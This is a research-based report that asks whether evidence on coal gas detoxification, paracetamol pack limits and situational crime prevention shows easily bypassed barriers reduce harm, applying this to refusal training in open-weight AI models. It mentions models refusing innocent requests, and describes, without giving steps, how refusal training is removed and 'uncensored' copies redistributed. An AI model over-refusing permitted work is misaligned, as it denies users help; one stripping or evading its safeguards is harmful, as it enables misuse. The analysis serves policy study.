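# What suicide prevention and crime prevention show about easily bypassed safeguards, and whether it applies to refusals in open-weight AI models

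## The question and the terms it needs

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Before publishing them, many developers give the model refusal training, which makes it decline requests the developer considers harmful. A skilled person with a copy of the weights can remove that training, so people disagree about how useful it is. Criminologists and suicide researchers have studied a more general version of this problem since the 1970s, asking how much harm a barrier prevents if a determined person can get around it.

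### Refusals in a model that anyone can copy

In refusal training, large numbers of workers teach the big companies' models when and how to refuse, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Even when nobody tampers with them, the models still comply with some harmful requests, and some users complain that a model has refused an innocent one.

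A company that keeps its model's weights private can also monitor what users ask, filter the answers and cut people off. A downloaded model comes with none of that supervision. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes in his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* between safeguards outside the model, which anyone running it can trivially switch off, and safeguards inside the parameters, which take some work to undo. Refusal training is inside the parameters, but undoing it takes only modest work. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, writes in the journal CTC Sentinel (2026) that removing a model's guardrails is "neither difficult nor necessarily expensive".

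A refusal-removed model is a copy of an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses. Users often call such copies "uncensored". Redistribution means copying and repackaging a refusal-removed model so that others can use it without doing the removal themselves. Hadley reports that altered copies circulate as freely as the originals, on the same public sites. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that a hosting site can delete a model, but nobody can recall the copies people have already saved.

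This makes it easy to conclude that the training is pointless. *Illusory Safety*, a paper on the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 and several commercial models that customers can adapt, comes close to saying so with the phrase "illusory and easily removed".

The reply is that most people who might misuse a model are not very determined. Bengio and colleagues partly agree. They write that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but that highly motivated malicious users remain a concern. They also think that deleting a model from the main hosting sites is a significant barrier to casual misusers, even though copies survive elsewhere. Defenders of refusal training sometimes compare it to the lock on a front door. The research literature has better-documented comparisons in coal gas, paracetamol packs, bridge barriers, speed bumps and car locks. People take these cases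 to show the value of friction, which is added effort, delay or discomfort that makes an act harder but not impossible.

### Situational crime prevention

Situational crime prevention means reducing crime by changing the immediate setting in which it happens. It leaves aside the offender's childhood, poverty and character. The textbook chapter *Situational measures and mechanisms* sets out the formal definition given in 1997 by Ronald Clarke, the criminologist who did most to build the approach. Under this definition, the measures target highly specific forms of crime and manage, design or manipulate the immediate environment as systematically and permanently as possible. They make crime harder, riskier, less rewarding or less excusable "as judged by a wide range of offenders".

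That last phrase matters for the dispute about refusals because it sets the standard of success. If a shop hangs its coats with the hooks facing in alternate directions, a thief can no longer grab an armful and run. He can still take one coat, or stand there and unhook ten, but the measure succeeds if enough thieves decide that those options are not worth it.

The College of Policing's *What is situational crime prevention?* (2022) describes two theories behind the approach. One is rational choice theory, which Derek Cornish and Clarke published in 1986. In the College's summary, potential offenders choose rationally whether and how to offend, looking for the most reward at the least risk. The textbook chapter describes a weaker, more believable version, in which offenders take some account of effort, risk and reward but don't weigh every option in advance or care only about money.

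The weak version is enough to explain how a barrier with a known way round it could work. Let *b* be what a person expects to gain from an act, and *c* the effort and risk they expect it to involve, measured on the same scale. They go ahead if *b* is greater than *c*. A barrier that adds friction *f* changes the decision only for people whose surplus, *b* − *c*, is above zero but no greater than *f*. A small *f* can therefore prevent a lot of harm if many people have a surplus just above zero, while a large *f* can prevent very little if the people who do most of the damage have a much larger surplus. To judge how much harm a weak barrier prevents, we need to know how these surpluses are distributed as well as the size of *f*.

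The relevant *f* is also the one the offender perceives. In 1997 Clarke changed his headings to "perceived effort" and "perceived risks". The chapter describes Gloria Laycock's study of three villages in South Wales, where the police encouraged householders to mark their property. Burglary fell, and Laycock attributed this to the publicity, which had persuaded local offenders that the scheme worked, though their real risks had not increased. A barrier can therefore deter more offending than its actual strength would suggest, at least until people find out how strong it is.

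The other theory is routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed in 1979. It holds that a predatory crime requires a likely offender and a suitable target to meet in the same place at the same time, with no capable guardian present. The guardian may be a person, such as a security guard, or a device, such as a lock. Later writers added that the offender must also have the means to carry out the crime. In AI, a company that serves a closed model can act as a guardian over its use, and a model whose refusals someone else has already removed gives the user means they may not have had.

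Cornish and Clarke eventually sorted the practical techniques, 25 of them, under five aims:

- more effort, as when a block of flats installs an entry phone
- more risk, as when a council improves the street lighting
- less reward, as when a shop attaches tags that stain a stolen garment
- less provocation, as when a city runs an orderly late-night taxi queue
- fewer excuses, as when a roadside display shows drivers their speed

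Refusal training mostly serves the first of these. It may also do a little for the last, since a refusal shows the user that the developer considers the request out of bounds, but that is a guess. The scheme is already applied to software. *Situational crime prevention*, a teaching module from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), counts firewalls and malware detection as situational measures, and treats online platform moderators as equivalent to staff who watch over a building.

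### Means restriction

The counterpart in suicide research is means restriction, which aims to prevent suicide by making a method harder to access or less deadly. It usually involves a law or a physical change that affects a whole population, so it doesn't depend on knowing who is at risk.

*Restricting Access to Methods of Suicide* gives the reasoning. Suicidal impulses are often brief. The availability of a method may influence whether someone acts at all, and also what happens if they do. And when a method becomes harder to reach, people do not always turn to another. If these premises hold, a barrier does not need to defeat anyone permanently. It needs to last longer than the crisis, after which the person may no longer want to die. (Anyone who is having thoughts of suicide can get help from a crisis line or a doctor.)

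The evidence is broad but uneven. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 systematic reviews covering 179 separate studies and concluded that several kinds of restriction work. It rated 12 of the reviews as critically low in quality and found that many of the reviews of barriers at heights drew on the same few sites. Fourteen reviews checked whether people had moved to another place or method, which is the most important question for this report.

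The two fields have been linked from the start. Clarke and Pat Mayhew studied the fall in British suicides after the domestic gas supply changed. They argued that if opportunity matters even for a decision as grave as suicide, it should matter more for crime, where they presumed the motives were less deep-rooted. This argument has a gap, because a shallow motive can still last. Someone who wants money today will probably want it next week, so a delay long enough to outlast a suicidal crisis may only postpone a theft. A result from suicide research supports a claim about crime or AI misuse only to the extent that the motive there also fades or was weak to begin with.

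### What can happen around a barrier

A safeguard can make the blocked act less common without reducing harm, because people may shift to another place, time, target or method. This shift is called displacement, or substitution in suicide research. For example, a thief who finds one bicycle locked may take the next one in the rack. UNODC says that research mostly does not support the common assumption among critics of weak barriers that displacement will cancel the benefit, and *Situational measures and mechanisms* reports that complete displacement seems to be very rare. Some displacement probably goes uncounted, however, because, as the chapter notes, researchers can detect a shift to the next street or to a similar crime much more easily than a shift to somewhere distant or to a different kind of offence.

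People can also easily see displacement where there is none. Some passengers on the London Underground were paying their fares with fake 50p coins. When fake £1 coins turned up too, local officials thought the same offenders had changed their method. Clarke thought it more likely that these were different people, because the £1 fakes appeared at different stations and took metalworking equipment to make, which the 50p ones did not.

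Diffusion of benefits is the opposite side-effect: a fall in harm beyond the places or people the measure covered. When the University of Surrey put cameras over three of its car parks, crime also fell at a nearby car park that the cameras did not cover. Combining these gives the quantity that an evaluation ought to estimate:

net effect = direct effect + diffusion of benefits − displacement

Adaptation means that offenders or suppliers learn to defeat a measure. A new design of safe may stop safe-cracking until somebody works out how to open it, and then manufacturers have to improve the design again. Unlike displacement, which is an offender's immediate response to a barrier, adaptation can make the barrier less effective over several years, so a study with a short follow-up can miss it entirely.

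Coverage is the share of available routes to a harm that a barrier applies to. From January 1971 all new cars in England came with steering column locks, but a thief could still look for an older car without one. Low coverage makes displacement easier, so a barrier can fail however strong it is. When an AI model refuses a harmful question, the other routes include search engines, books and any model that doesn't refuse it.

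Much of the evidence comes from interrupted time series, which are studies that compare the trend before a measure with the level and trend after it. If deaths had been falling by 2 per cent a year for a decade and then dropped by a fifth in the year a law took effect, the earlier trend would not explain the larger drop. This design accounts for the existing trend but does not rule out something else having changed in the same year, so the better studies also look at a comparison group or a place without the measure.

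### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who cite these cases in defence of refusal training tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

The opportunity claim is that opportunity affects how much harm occurs. If it is true, people who mean to do harm will not always find a way, and an easy opening may tempt people who were not looking for one. In a classic 1928 study, large numbers of schoolchildren cheated in tests, lied about it or stole when given the chance. But evidence for the opportunity claim is not always evidence about weak barriers. If a government removes a hazard so thoroughly that nobody can bring it back, and harm falls, the fall shows that opportunity matters but not what partly removing the hazard would have done.

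The weak-barrier claim is that a barrier still reduces harm even when people can get around it. A case supports this claim only if ordinary people could have found and used a way around the barrier, and total harm fell even after accounting for displacement. Limits on what one shop will sell to one customer are a natural test because the customer can go to another shop.

The shared-bypass claim is that a barrier still reduces harm even if one person can remove it for everyone. The case for refusal training on an open-weight model depends on this claim. A driver who steers round a speed bump leaves it in the road for the next driver, who faces the same *f*. Someone who strips a model of its refusals and redistributes it lowers *f* for everybody who comes afterwards. Those later users still have to learn that the copy exists, find it and get it to run. They may also have to put up with worse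 answers, because, according to CTC Sentinel, removing refusals can damage a model's performance. These obstacles may put some people off, but how many is an empirical question that a study of speed bumps cannot settle.

If a barrier still reduces harm after someone has removed it for everyone, then weak barriers can work, and if weak barriers can work, then opportunity matters. The reverse does not follow, so even a very large effect in a case about opportunity is no evidence about a shared bypass. The cases below are therefore sorted by which of these claims they support. The cases closest to the AI problem are those where a few skilled people can do the work for many others, such as by making methamphetamine or building tools that get past internet blocks.

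## Coal gas in British homes

For much of the twentieth century, British households cooked and heated their homes with gas made from coal. The gas was poisonous because it contained carbon monoxide. *Suicide and Deliberate Self-Harm* (Wells, 1981) describes how it spread into homes in the early 1900s and how suicides followed. In 1912, the rate of suicide by domestic gas in England and Wales was 5 per million among men and 2 per million among women. In the peak year, 1958, the rates were 67 and 51, and gas accounted for half of all suicides. By 1977, it accounted for almost none, and the total number of suicides was about a quarter lower.

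### How the supply lost its carbon monoxide

When the state took over the gas industry in 1948, all gas still came from coal, and between 10 and 20 per cent of it was carbon monoxide. In the early 1950s engineers worked out how to make gas from oil products. This gas also contained a lot of carbon monoxide at first, but manufacturers soon cut this to about 1 per cent. Oil-based gas grew from about 7 per cent of the domestic supply in 1955 to 64 per cent in 1969. Natural gas, which has virtually no carbon monoxide, began to arrive in 1958 and made up 69 per cent of the supply by 1971.

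The industry made these changes for economic and technical reasons, not to prevent suicide. Researchers therefore treat the episode as a natural experiment, meaning a change that happens for reasons unrelated to the outcome being studied. When a government restricts a method of suicide because deaths are rising, it often takes other measures against suicide at the same time, which makes the effects hard to separate. The gas industry had no such programme, but the change took well over a decade, and other developments in Britain during those years could also have affected the suicide rate.

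### What happened to suicide

The psychiatrist Norman Kreitman made the first detailed case that the new gas had reduced suicide. In *The coal gas story* (1976), he analysed suicide rates from 1960 to 1971 for England and Wales and for Scotland. He used the shares of the three kinds of gas and the carbon monoxide content of each to estimate how much carbon monoxide reached the average household each year. That amount fell gradually between 1957 and 1962 and then steeply. Suicides by gas fell at the same time, among both sexes and in every age group.

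The total suicide rate in England and Wales also fell every year between 1963 and 1970, from 12.1 to 8.0 per 100,000. The rate fell by about a third for both sexes, from 14 to 9.5 among men and from 9.9 to 6.6 among women. It fell least among people aged 15 to 24, by 13 per cent for men and 16 per cent for women. It fell by 38 per cent among men over 45 and most among women over 75, by 46 per cent. Wells calculates that 6,700 more people would have died over the period if the 1963 rate had continued. He also notes that the rate for all methods other than gas rose slightly, so the fall in gas deaths was large enough to account for the whole decline. The decline levelled off in 1971, the year in which the average carbon monoxide content dropped below 2 per cent.

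The fall in suicides does not appear to have come from coroners recording them as something else. Wells reports no compensating rise in gas or drowning deaths with accidental or open verdicts. Other poisoning deaths not recorded as suicides did rise, but by much too little to explain the fall.

Other changes in the same period might also have reduced suicide. General practitioners in England and Wales wrote 2.4 million prescriptions for antidepressants in 1963 and 5.8 million in 1970. The Samaritans, a charity that offers a confidential listening service, had 12,000 new clients in 1964 and more than 156,000 in 1972. An early comparison of 15 pairs of towns suggested that suicide fell where the Samaritans had a branch, but researchers who repeated it with new comparison towns found no significant difference. The national decline in suicide also stopped in the early 1970s, while the charity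 was still growing. Hospitals became better at treating poisoning, and doctors switched patients to safer sedatives.

Any of these may have helped, but the international figures make it hard to attribute most of the fall to them. A study for the World Health Organization compared 18 European countries between 1961–63 and 1972–74. The suicide rate rose in 15 of them and fell by 34 per cent in England and Wales, 21 per cent in Greece and 3 per cent in Scotland. Wells argues that other countries also had better hospital treatment and safer drugs, and that only the change in the gas was unique to England and Wales. That change was not unique, because Scotland and the Netherlands removed the carbon monoxide from their gas at around the same time, and their suicide totals did not fall in the same way.

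### How many of the deaths other methods replaced

Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, brought the case into criminology. They reported that annual suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while the share involving gas fell from 40 per cent to almost nothing. They took this as unusually clear evidence that blocking an opportunity does not lead to displacement, where people switch to another method, even when they are strongly motivated. They based their argument about crime on this finding.

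"Does not lead to displacement" is too strong. The share of gas deaths that other methods did not replace can be estimated as:

share not replaced = (fall in gas deaths − rise in deaths by other methods) ÷ fall in gas deaths

*Controlling Crime Facilitators*, a review by the suicide researcher David Lester, reports Clarke and Mayhew's finding that gas accounted for 2,637 of 5,298 suicides in 1958 and 8 of 3,944 in 1977. Gas suicides therefore fell by 2,629, while suicides by other methods rose by 1,275, from 2,661 to 3,936. The net fall of 1,354 is about 52 per cent of the fall in gas suicides. That share would be zero if everyone who would have used gas had died by another method, and 100 per cent if nobody had.

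The answer depends a good deal on the years chosen. The table adds Clarke and Mayhew's shorter period and a third period, for which a written answer in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, lists deaths by sex.

| England and Wales | Fall in gas deaths | Rise in deaths by other methods | Share not replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 to 1977 | 2,629 | 1,275 | 52% |
| 1963 to 1975 | about 2,260 | about 240 | 89% |
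| 1965 to 1974 | 1,658 | 458 | 72% |
| 1965 to 1974, men | 958 | 332 | 65% |
| 1965 to 1974, women | 700 | 126 | 82% |

The 89 per cent figure is probably too high, because recorded suicides were unusually low in 1975. According to an answer in Hansard (1977), they fell by 206 between 1974 and 1975, while deaths in which the coroner could not determine intent rose by 204, so some of that year's fall may reflect a change in verdicts. Ending the calculation in 1974 lowers the share to about 81 per cent. The 52 per cent figure may be too low, because its period runs to 1977, when suicide rates had begun to rise again after the gas was already safe.

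All of these estimates assume that gas deaths and deaths by other methods would both have stayed at their starting levels if the gas had stayed poisonous. They also assume that coroners applied the same standard throughout. The assumption about other methods matters most, because the formula counts every extra death by another method as a replacement, whatever caused it. Between 1963 and 1975, the population grew by roughly 4 per cent. At a constant rate, that growth alone would have added about 130 deaths by other methods, more than half of the rise in that row.

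### Unemployment, age and sex

Rising unemployment is one reason to think that deaths by other methods would have risen anyway. Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, noted that British suicide rates fell between 1962 and 1971 while unemployment rose, although the two had previously moved together in Britain and were doing so in other developed countries. When they excluded gas deaths, the usual relationship returned. Unemployment and suicide by other methods had a correlation of +0.88 between 1955 and 1980, and +0.70 between 1964 and 1974.

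On this reading, some of the "replacements" in the table were deaths that a worsening economy would have caused anyway, so the true share not replaced is higher than the estimate. But if people switched from gas to other methods while unemployment happened to be rising, suicides by those methods would show much the same correlation with unemployment, even if neither caused the other. Kreitman and Platt themselves thought the link between unemployment and suicide was complex and probably largely indirect.

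Older men appear to have made little switch from gas to other methods. *Method availability and the prevention of suicide* (Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel, 2000) analysed suicides in England and Wales from 1950 to 1975 by method, age and sex. Among women and younger men, a rise in fatal overdoses partly offset the fall in gas deaths, and no other method showed an immediate increase. Kreitman had also found a marked rise in non-gas suicide in some groups. Among older men, overdoses rose only slightly and suicide by every other method fell.

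Older men also died less often by methods other than gas, which safer gas cannot directly explain. Something else, perhaps better treatment or living conditions, was probably reducing suicide in this group and would have lowered the total even if the gas had stayed the same. It could also have hidden some substitution. For example, if deaths by other methods would have fallen by 300 but fell by only 200 because 100 people switched to those methods, the formula would show no substitution.

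This may be why the published estimates of the benefit look largest where the cause is least clear. Older men had some of the biggest falls in total suicide, and Gunnell and colleagues attribute only part of the overall decline in the 1960s to the change in the gas. The table's breakdown by sex can't replace their analysis because it combines older and younger men, whose experiences were very different.

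### Other countries

If the British result is general, it should appear wherever the gas changed. Lim, Buckley and colleagues (2021) collected figures from many of these countries in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*. Suicide by domestic gas fell in all 13 places where they could compare rates before and after the change. Suicide by other methods rose in eight, fell in two and did not clearly change in three. Steeg and colleagues relied mainly on this review for their summary of the gas evidence, so the two are not independent.

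The next table uses the national rates that Lim and colleagues compiled. The changes are in deaths per 100,000 people, and small discrepancies come from rounding.

| Country and years | Gas as a share of suicides at the start | Change, gas | Change, other methods | Change, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland, 1962–75 | 46% | −4.0 | +3.1 | −0.9 |
| Netherlands, 1962–73 | 21% | −1.4 | +3.4 | +2.1 |
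| West Germany, 1963–76 | 12% | −2.2 | +4.5 | +2.3 |
| Switzerland, 1954–65 | 16% | −1.9 | −2.2 | −4.1 |
| United States, 1950–70 | 6% | −0.7 | +0.9 | +0.2 |
| Japan, 1969–82 | 8% | −0.5 | +3.4 | +3.0 |

The substitution formula does not work for several of these countries. In the Netherlands, deaths by other methods rose by two and a half times as much as gas deaths fell, so even if everyone who would have used gas had switched methods, that would explain only about two-fifths of the rise. In Switzerland, total suicides fell by twice as much as gas deaths did, which safer gas cannot fully explain. The background trend in these countries was larger than the effect being measured. In the United States and Japan, gas accounted for so few suicides that the effect of removing it would have been hard to detect in the total.

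Researchers have therefore tried to separate displacement to other methods from the underlying trend in suicide, with mixed results. In *Crime as Opportunity*, Clarke and Mayhew (1989) compared England and Wales with Scotland and the Netherlands. They took a rise in poisoning by solids and liquids as a sign of displacement, and a rise across all other methods as a sign that suicide was increasing for unrelated reasons. They concluded that such an unrelated increase had masked the benefit in Scotland and the Netherlands, but accepted that their evidence did not rule out displacement.

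Lester reanalysed the Dutch figures and found evidence of displacement. He and his colleagues found no apparent displacement in Scotland, Switzerland or Northern Ireland. In the United States, men may have moved to another source of carbon monoxide, while women apparently did not. In Japan, other methods were becoming more common throughout, but the rise slowed once the supply of toxic gas began to shrink, whereas displacement would have sped it up. These studies counted displacement only when the rise in other methods was statistically significant, and a real shift could easily miss that threshold in a few years of data from a small country.

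The Netherlands also allowed a comparison within one country because its provinces switched to natural gas at different times. Wells reports a preliminary finding that suicide rose as much in the provinces that already had natural gas as in those still waiting for it. Kreitman replied that coal gas had never been a popular method there, so little difference should be expected. That reply is only partly convincing, because Lim and colleagues' figures attribute about a fifth of Dutch suicides in 1962 to gas. A benefit of that size should be visible if the provinces were otherwise similar.

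Scotland is even harder to reconcile with the simple account of the British decline, because gas accounted for nearly half of suicides there too. In *Suicide in England and Wales and in Scotland*, Crombie examined why the two rates converged in the late 1960s and why Scotland's was higher from 1970. He traced the divergence to people over 45, whose rates fell by different amounts, and did not find that differences in coal gas suicide explained it. This fits what Gunnell and colleagues found among older men. The change in gas supply probably does not account for the whole fall in England and Wales, which seems to have had some additional cause.

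Lim and colleagues also looked for substitution across 29 restrictions on gas, pesticides and medicines. They plotted the change in deaths from each restricted poison against the change in deaths by other methods. A slope of −1 would have meant full replacement, and they found −0.06, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.14. They concluded that the changes in other methods were coincidental. The result is weaker than it looks because their fitted line treats the change in other methods as the explanatory variable, and unrelated swings in that variable flatten the line even when people are switching methods. Lim and colleagues also report that increases in other methods were most common after domestic gas changes and between 1960 and 1975, the period at issue here.

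Switching to other methods probably did not replace all the gas deaths in England and Wales. For that to have happened, deaths by other methods would have had to be falling steeply in every group for unrelated reasons, and there is little sign of this except among older men. Defensible estimates of the share of gas deaths that were not replaced range from about half to nine-tenths, depending on the years and the assumed trend. The evidence from other countries is a reason not to expect the same share elsewhere.

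### Why people did not all switch

Clarke and Mayhew's explanation was that people choose suicide when they have access to a method that is "neither too difficult nor repugnant" to them. Some of the people who would have used gas found the remaining methods unacceptable. Lester adds that many people, when asked hypothetically, say they would consider only one method. Wells suggests that surviving an attempt with the new gas may have changed how some people felt about dying, although he admits that nobody understood these matters well.

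Under the earlier model, gas suicides were not replaced by suicides using other methods when the next method was too hard for the person, or when the crisis passed before they used it. Whether this finding applies to crime therefore depends on how easy the alternatives are, as well as on how deep the motive is. A thief who only wants to get home can take almost any other unlocked car if he fails to start the first. Gunnell and colleagues make the same point about suicide, concluding that the effect of removing a method depends on how popular it was and on whether people have acceptable alternatives.

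### A change that no household could undo

Once a street had switched to natural gas, residents could not put the carbon monoxide back. The switch eventually reached almost every home with a gas supply, so people could not find coal gas next door either. Lim and colleagues suggest that this coverage and the relative speed of the switch explain why it worked more consistently than rules on car exhaust. Those rules applied only to new vehicles, so their coverage grew slowly as people replaced their old ones, and deaths from car exhaust fell in some countries and rose in others.

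The case is therefore good evidence for the opportunity claim. Many deaths were prevented even though other methods remained available, so it is also evidence that people do not always switch to another method. It tells us very little about barriers that people can remove or bypass, because no one had a chance to restore the old gas. If tenants could have restored it by turning a valve, some people in a crisis would presumably have done so and others would not, but we cannot estimate how many from the figures in this section. A closer parallel in AI would be keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data so that the model never learns it, whereas refusal training leaves that knowledge in the model.

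## Limits on paracetamol pack sizes

In September 1998 the United Kingdom limited how much paracetamol (acetaminophen) a shop could sell to one customer at a time. Households could not undo the change to their gas supply, but anyone can get around the paracetamol limit by going to another shop, which makes it the clearest example of an easily bypassed barrier. Deaths from paracetamol overdose fell after the limit took effect, but researchers still disagree about how much of the fall it caused.

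### Rules about selling

*Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning* (Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed, 2007) describes limits set partly by law and partly by voluntary agreement. The law capped pack sizes and let pharmacies sell packs twice as large as those in supermarkets and other shops. It also capped each purchase without a prescription at about three times the largest pack. At the same time, the government agreed a much lower voluntary limit on each purchase with manufacturers and retailers, and this is the limit most shoppers encounter at the till. The government put similar limits on aspirin so that people would not switch to it.

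All of these limits apply to a single transaction. Once a customer has paid, the next shop starts again from zero.

### How a limit on each purchase could save lives

The policy drew partly on interviews with people who had come to hospital after an overdose. *Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths* (Hawton, Bergen and colleagues, 2013) reports that many of them said they had acted on impulse and used what was already in the house. Most households buy paracetamol for headaches and have no reason to get round a limit, so smaller packs leave less at home. Someone in a crisis would then have to go out for more, and in that time the crisis might pass or somebody might notice.

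In the terms of the earlier model, the friction *f* is close to zero for a person who plans ahead and much larger for one who acts within minutes. (Anyone who has taken too much paracetamol needs medical help immediately, even if they feel well.)

Later interviews mostly fit this account. Brand, Bale and colleagues (2024), in *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England*, studied 127 people who came to an Oxford hospital over eight months of 2022. Of these, 77 per cent took paracetamol that was already in the home, 17 per cent had bought it for the overdose, and the rest took some of each. The buyers had a stronger wish to die, scoring 11 on average against 7 on a scale of intent that runs to 38. The 77 per cent may be a little high, because households may have been keeping more medicine than usual due to the pandemic.

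The pattern was less clear among people who had taken larger overdoses. *A multicentre programme of clinical and public health research* (Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith, 2013) reports interviews with 60 such patients in Oxford. Half had acted within an hour of first thinking about it, and about half had used tablets from home. But nearly a third of those who had bought paracetamol for the overdose had also planned it for less than an hour, so having to go out and buy tablets does not always give the impulse time to pass. Nine patients knew about the limit and had split their purchases to get round it. About 90 per cent of those who answered said they would have taken an overdose even if the packs had been smaller.

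We cannot learn from these interviews how many people the limit helped, because anyone who gave up after finding little at home, or after one shop refused to sell them more, would not have been in hospital to be interviewed. The rules could also prevent a death without preventing the overdose, and there is some evidence that they worked this way. In Oxford, hospital presentations for non-fatal paracetamol overdoses averaged 567 a year before the rules and 602 afterwards. But *UK legislation on analgesic packs*, a 2004 before-and-after study by Hawton's group, found that large paracetamol overdoses fell by 20 per cent in the second and third years (95 per cent confidence interval 9 to 29 per cent).

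Five of the six other early studies that Steeg and colleagues summarise did find a fall in hospital admissions for self-poisoning, of 11 to 31 per cent. Most of those studies followed patients for only a year or two, whereas the Oxford figures cover the eleven years after the rules took effect.

### The main evidence that deaths fell

Hawton and colleagues' 2013 BMJ paper is the most thorough evaluation in favour of the rules. They used quarterly counts of paracetamol deaths in England and Wales from 1993 to 2009, covering 23 quarters before the rules and 45 after. They also used figures from 1995 to 2009 on how many people with liver damage from paracetamol joined the transplant waiting list and how many received a transplant. They left out deaths in which the person had also taken another drug, except alcohol, because that drug might have been the cause.

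They fitted an interrupted time series of this form:

deaths in quarter *t* = β₀ + β₁*t* + β₂*L* + β₃*q* + error

*L* is 0 before the rules and 1 afterwards, and *q* counts the quarters since the rules began. β₀ and β₁ describe the level and trend before the rules. β₂ is the step when the rules began, and β₃ is the change in slope afterwards. To estimate the average effect, the researchers extended the old trend forward and measured the gap between it and the new line at the midpoint of the later period.

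| Outcome, England and Wales | Average change per quarter | 95% confidence interval | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paracetamol deaths, suicide or open verdict | −17 | −25 to −9 | −43% |
| The same, plus accidental deaths | −22 | −30 to −14 | not given |
| Registrations for a liver transplant | −11 | −20 to −1 | −61% |
| Liver transplants carried out | −3 | −12 to 6 | not significant |
| Deaths from other drugs, suicide or open verdict | −87 | −145 to −29 | −25% |

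A coroner gives an open verdict when there is too little evidence to say whether the person meant to die. A drop of 17 deaths a quarter adds up to 765 fewer deaths over eleven and a quarter years, or 990 fewer with accidental deaths included.

The evidence on liver disease is weaker than the evidence on deaths, and later writers have sometimes overstated it. The 61 per cent fall was in registrations for a liver transplant, and the number of transplants may not have fallen at all. But the abstract of Gunnell and colleagues' report describes it as a fall in transplants, and *Still dealing with paracetamol overdoses*, a study of Scottish hospital data, applies the figure to both deaths and transplants.

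Hawton and colleagues checked the result on deaths in several ways. Paracetamol deaths had been rising before 1998, and the 43 per cent estimate assumes they would have kept rising for another eleven years. When the researchers assumed no further rise, the estimated fall was still 35 per cent. Adjusting for deaths from other drugs, or for suicides by all other methods, hardly changed the estimate. Hospitals were getting better at treating paracetamol poisoning throughout the period, but the researchers argue that gradual improvement is unlikely to explain a sudden drop in deaths.

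That argument depends on the start date. Manufacturers had begun to change their packs about nine months before the law took effect, so the researchers also tried January 1998 as the starting point. Deaths still fell significantly over the following years, but the analysis no longer showed a sudden drop. Either a phased introduction or a decline that began for some other reason could produce this result. Without a clear drop at the start, the case for the rules depends more on comparing paracetamol with other causes of death.

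### How the comparison changes the answer

An interrupted time series needs an estimate of what would have happened without the measure. Hawton and colleagues based theirs mainly on the earlier trend in paracetamol deaths. Morgan and colleagues, who had published their study six years before, asked whether paracetamol deaths had fallen more than other deaths did over the same years. For each year from 1993 to 2004, they calculated:

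ratio = death rate in the comparison series ÷ death rate from paracetamol

If overdoses were becoming less common in general, both rates might drop by a quarter and the ratio would stay the same, whereas the ratio would jump if the rules lowered only the paracetamol rate.

Paracetamol deaths peaked at 8.8 per million people in 1997 and had fallen to 5.3 per million by 2004. Morgan and colleagues found a sudden drop of 2.69 per million when the rules came in, which was very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.003). But some of the comparison series dropped too. *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?* (Buckley and Gunnell, 2007), a reply that the journal published on the same day, argued that each comparison could mislead. The table lists the findings beside the reply's objections.

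| Comparison series | What happened when the rules began | Why the comparison may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | Deaths fell in a similar way | The rules limited aspirin as well |
| Antidepressants | Difference from paracetamol not significant | Doctors were moving patients to newer, safer drugs |
| Compounds of paracetamol and another drug | Deaths fell less at first, then declined faster | Some of these people had also taken ordinary paracetamol |
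| Suicide by methods other than drugs | No matching drop | Cleaner car exhausts were reducing some of these deaths |

The aspirin comparison is almost useless for this purpose. If the rules cut aspirin and paracetamol deaths by the same proportion, the ratio between them would be the same as if the rules had done nothing. Buckley and Gunnell go further and count the fall in aspirin deaths as evidence for the rules. That is reasonable only if nothing else was reducing overdoses at the time, which is the point in dispute.

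The compounds are a better comparison because the pack limits did not cover them. When the limits began, deaths from the compounds fell less than deaths from paracetamol, as expected if the limits worked. If some deaths recorded under the compounds were caused by ordinary paracetamol taken as well, the limits may have prevented some of those deaths too, and the true difference would be larger.

Morgan and colleagues concluded that there was little evidence that paracetamol deaths fell more than deaths from other drugs or suicides by other methods. Their own results do not fit the conclusion about other methods very well. The ratio of suicides by other methods to paracetamol deaths jumped when the rules came in (p = 0.025), which they attribute to the fall in paracetamol deaths. Both kinds of death declined at similar rates afterwards, but a one-off change in packaging might well cause a single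 drop rather than a steeper decline.

Deaths involving antidepressants fell at about the same time as the 1998 pack limits, though nobody limited antidepressant sales that year, and this is the most serious problem for defenders of the rules. Safer prescribing could explain a gradual decline, but it less obviously explains a drop in the same year as the limits. But Morgan and colleagues had only twelve annual figures, six on each side of the change, and the difference they failed to confirm for antidepressants had a p-value of 0.108. They say their intervals were narrow enough to detect a fairly small divergence. With so few figures, they could still have missed a moderate effect of the rules, and Buckley and Gunnell rightly say that failing to rule out chance does not prove the rules had no effect.

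Morgan and colleagues counted deaths among people who had taken paracetamol along with other drugs. If another drug caused some of those deaths, limits on paracetamol could not have prevented them. Some people may also have taken both paracetamol and an antidepressant, which would make the two series look more alike than they should. Hawton and colleagues avoided these problems by counting only deaths from paracetamol alone, with or without alcohol.

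Their figures still leave a lot of room for disagreement about the size of the effect. A fall of 17 deaths a quarter is 43 per cent of the expected number, so that number must have been about 40. If paracetamol deaths would have fallen by 25 per cent even without the rules, as deaths from other drugs did, the expected number would have been about 30. The rules would then have prevented about 7 deaths a quarter, or roughly 320 over the whole period instead of 765.

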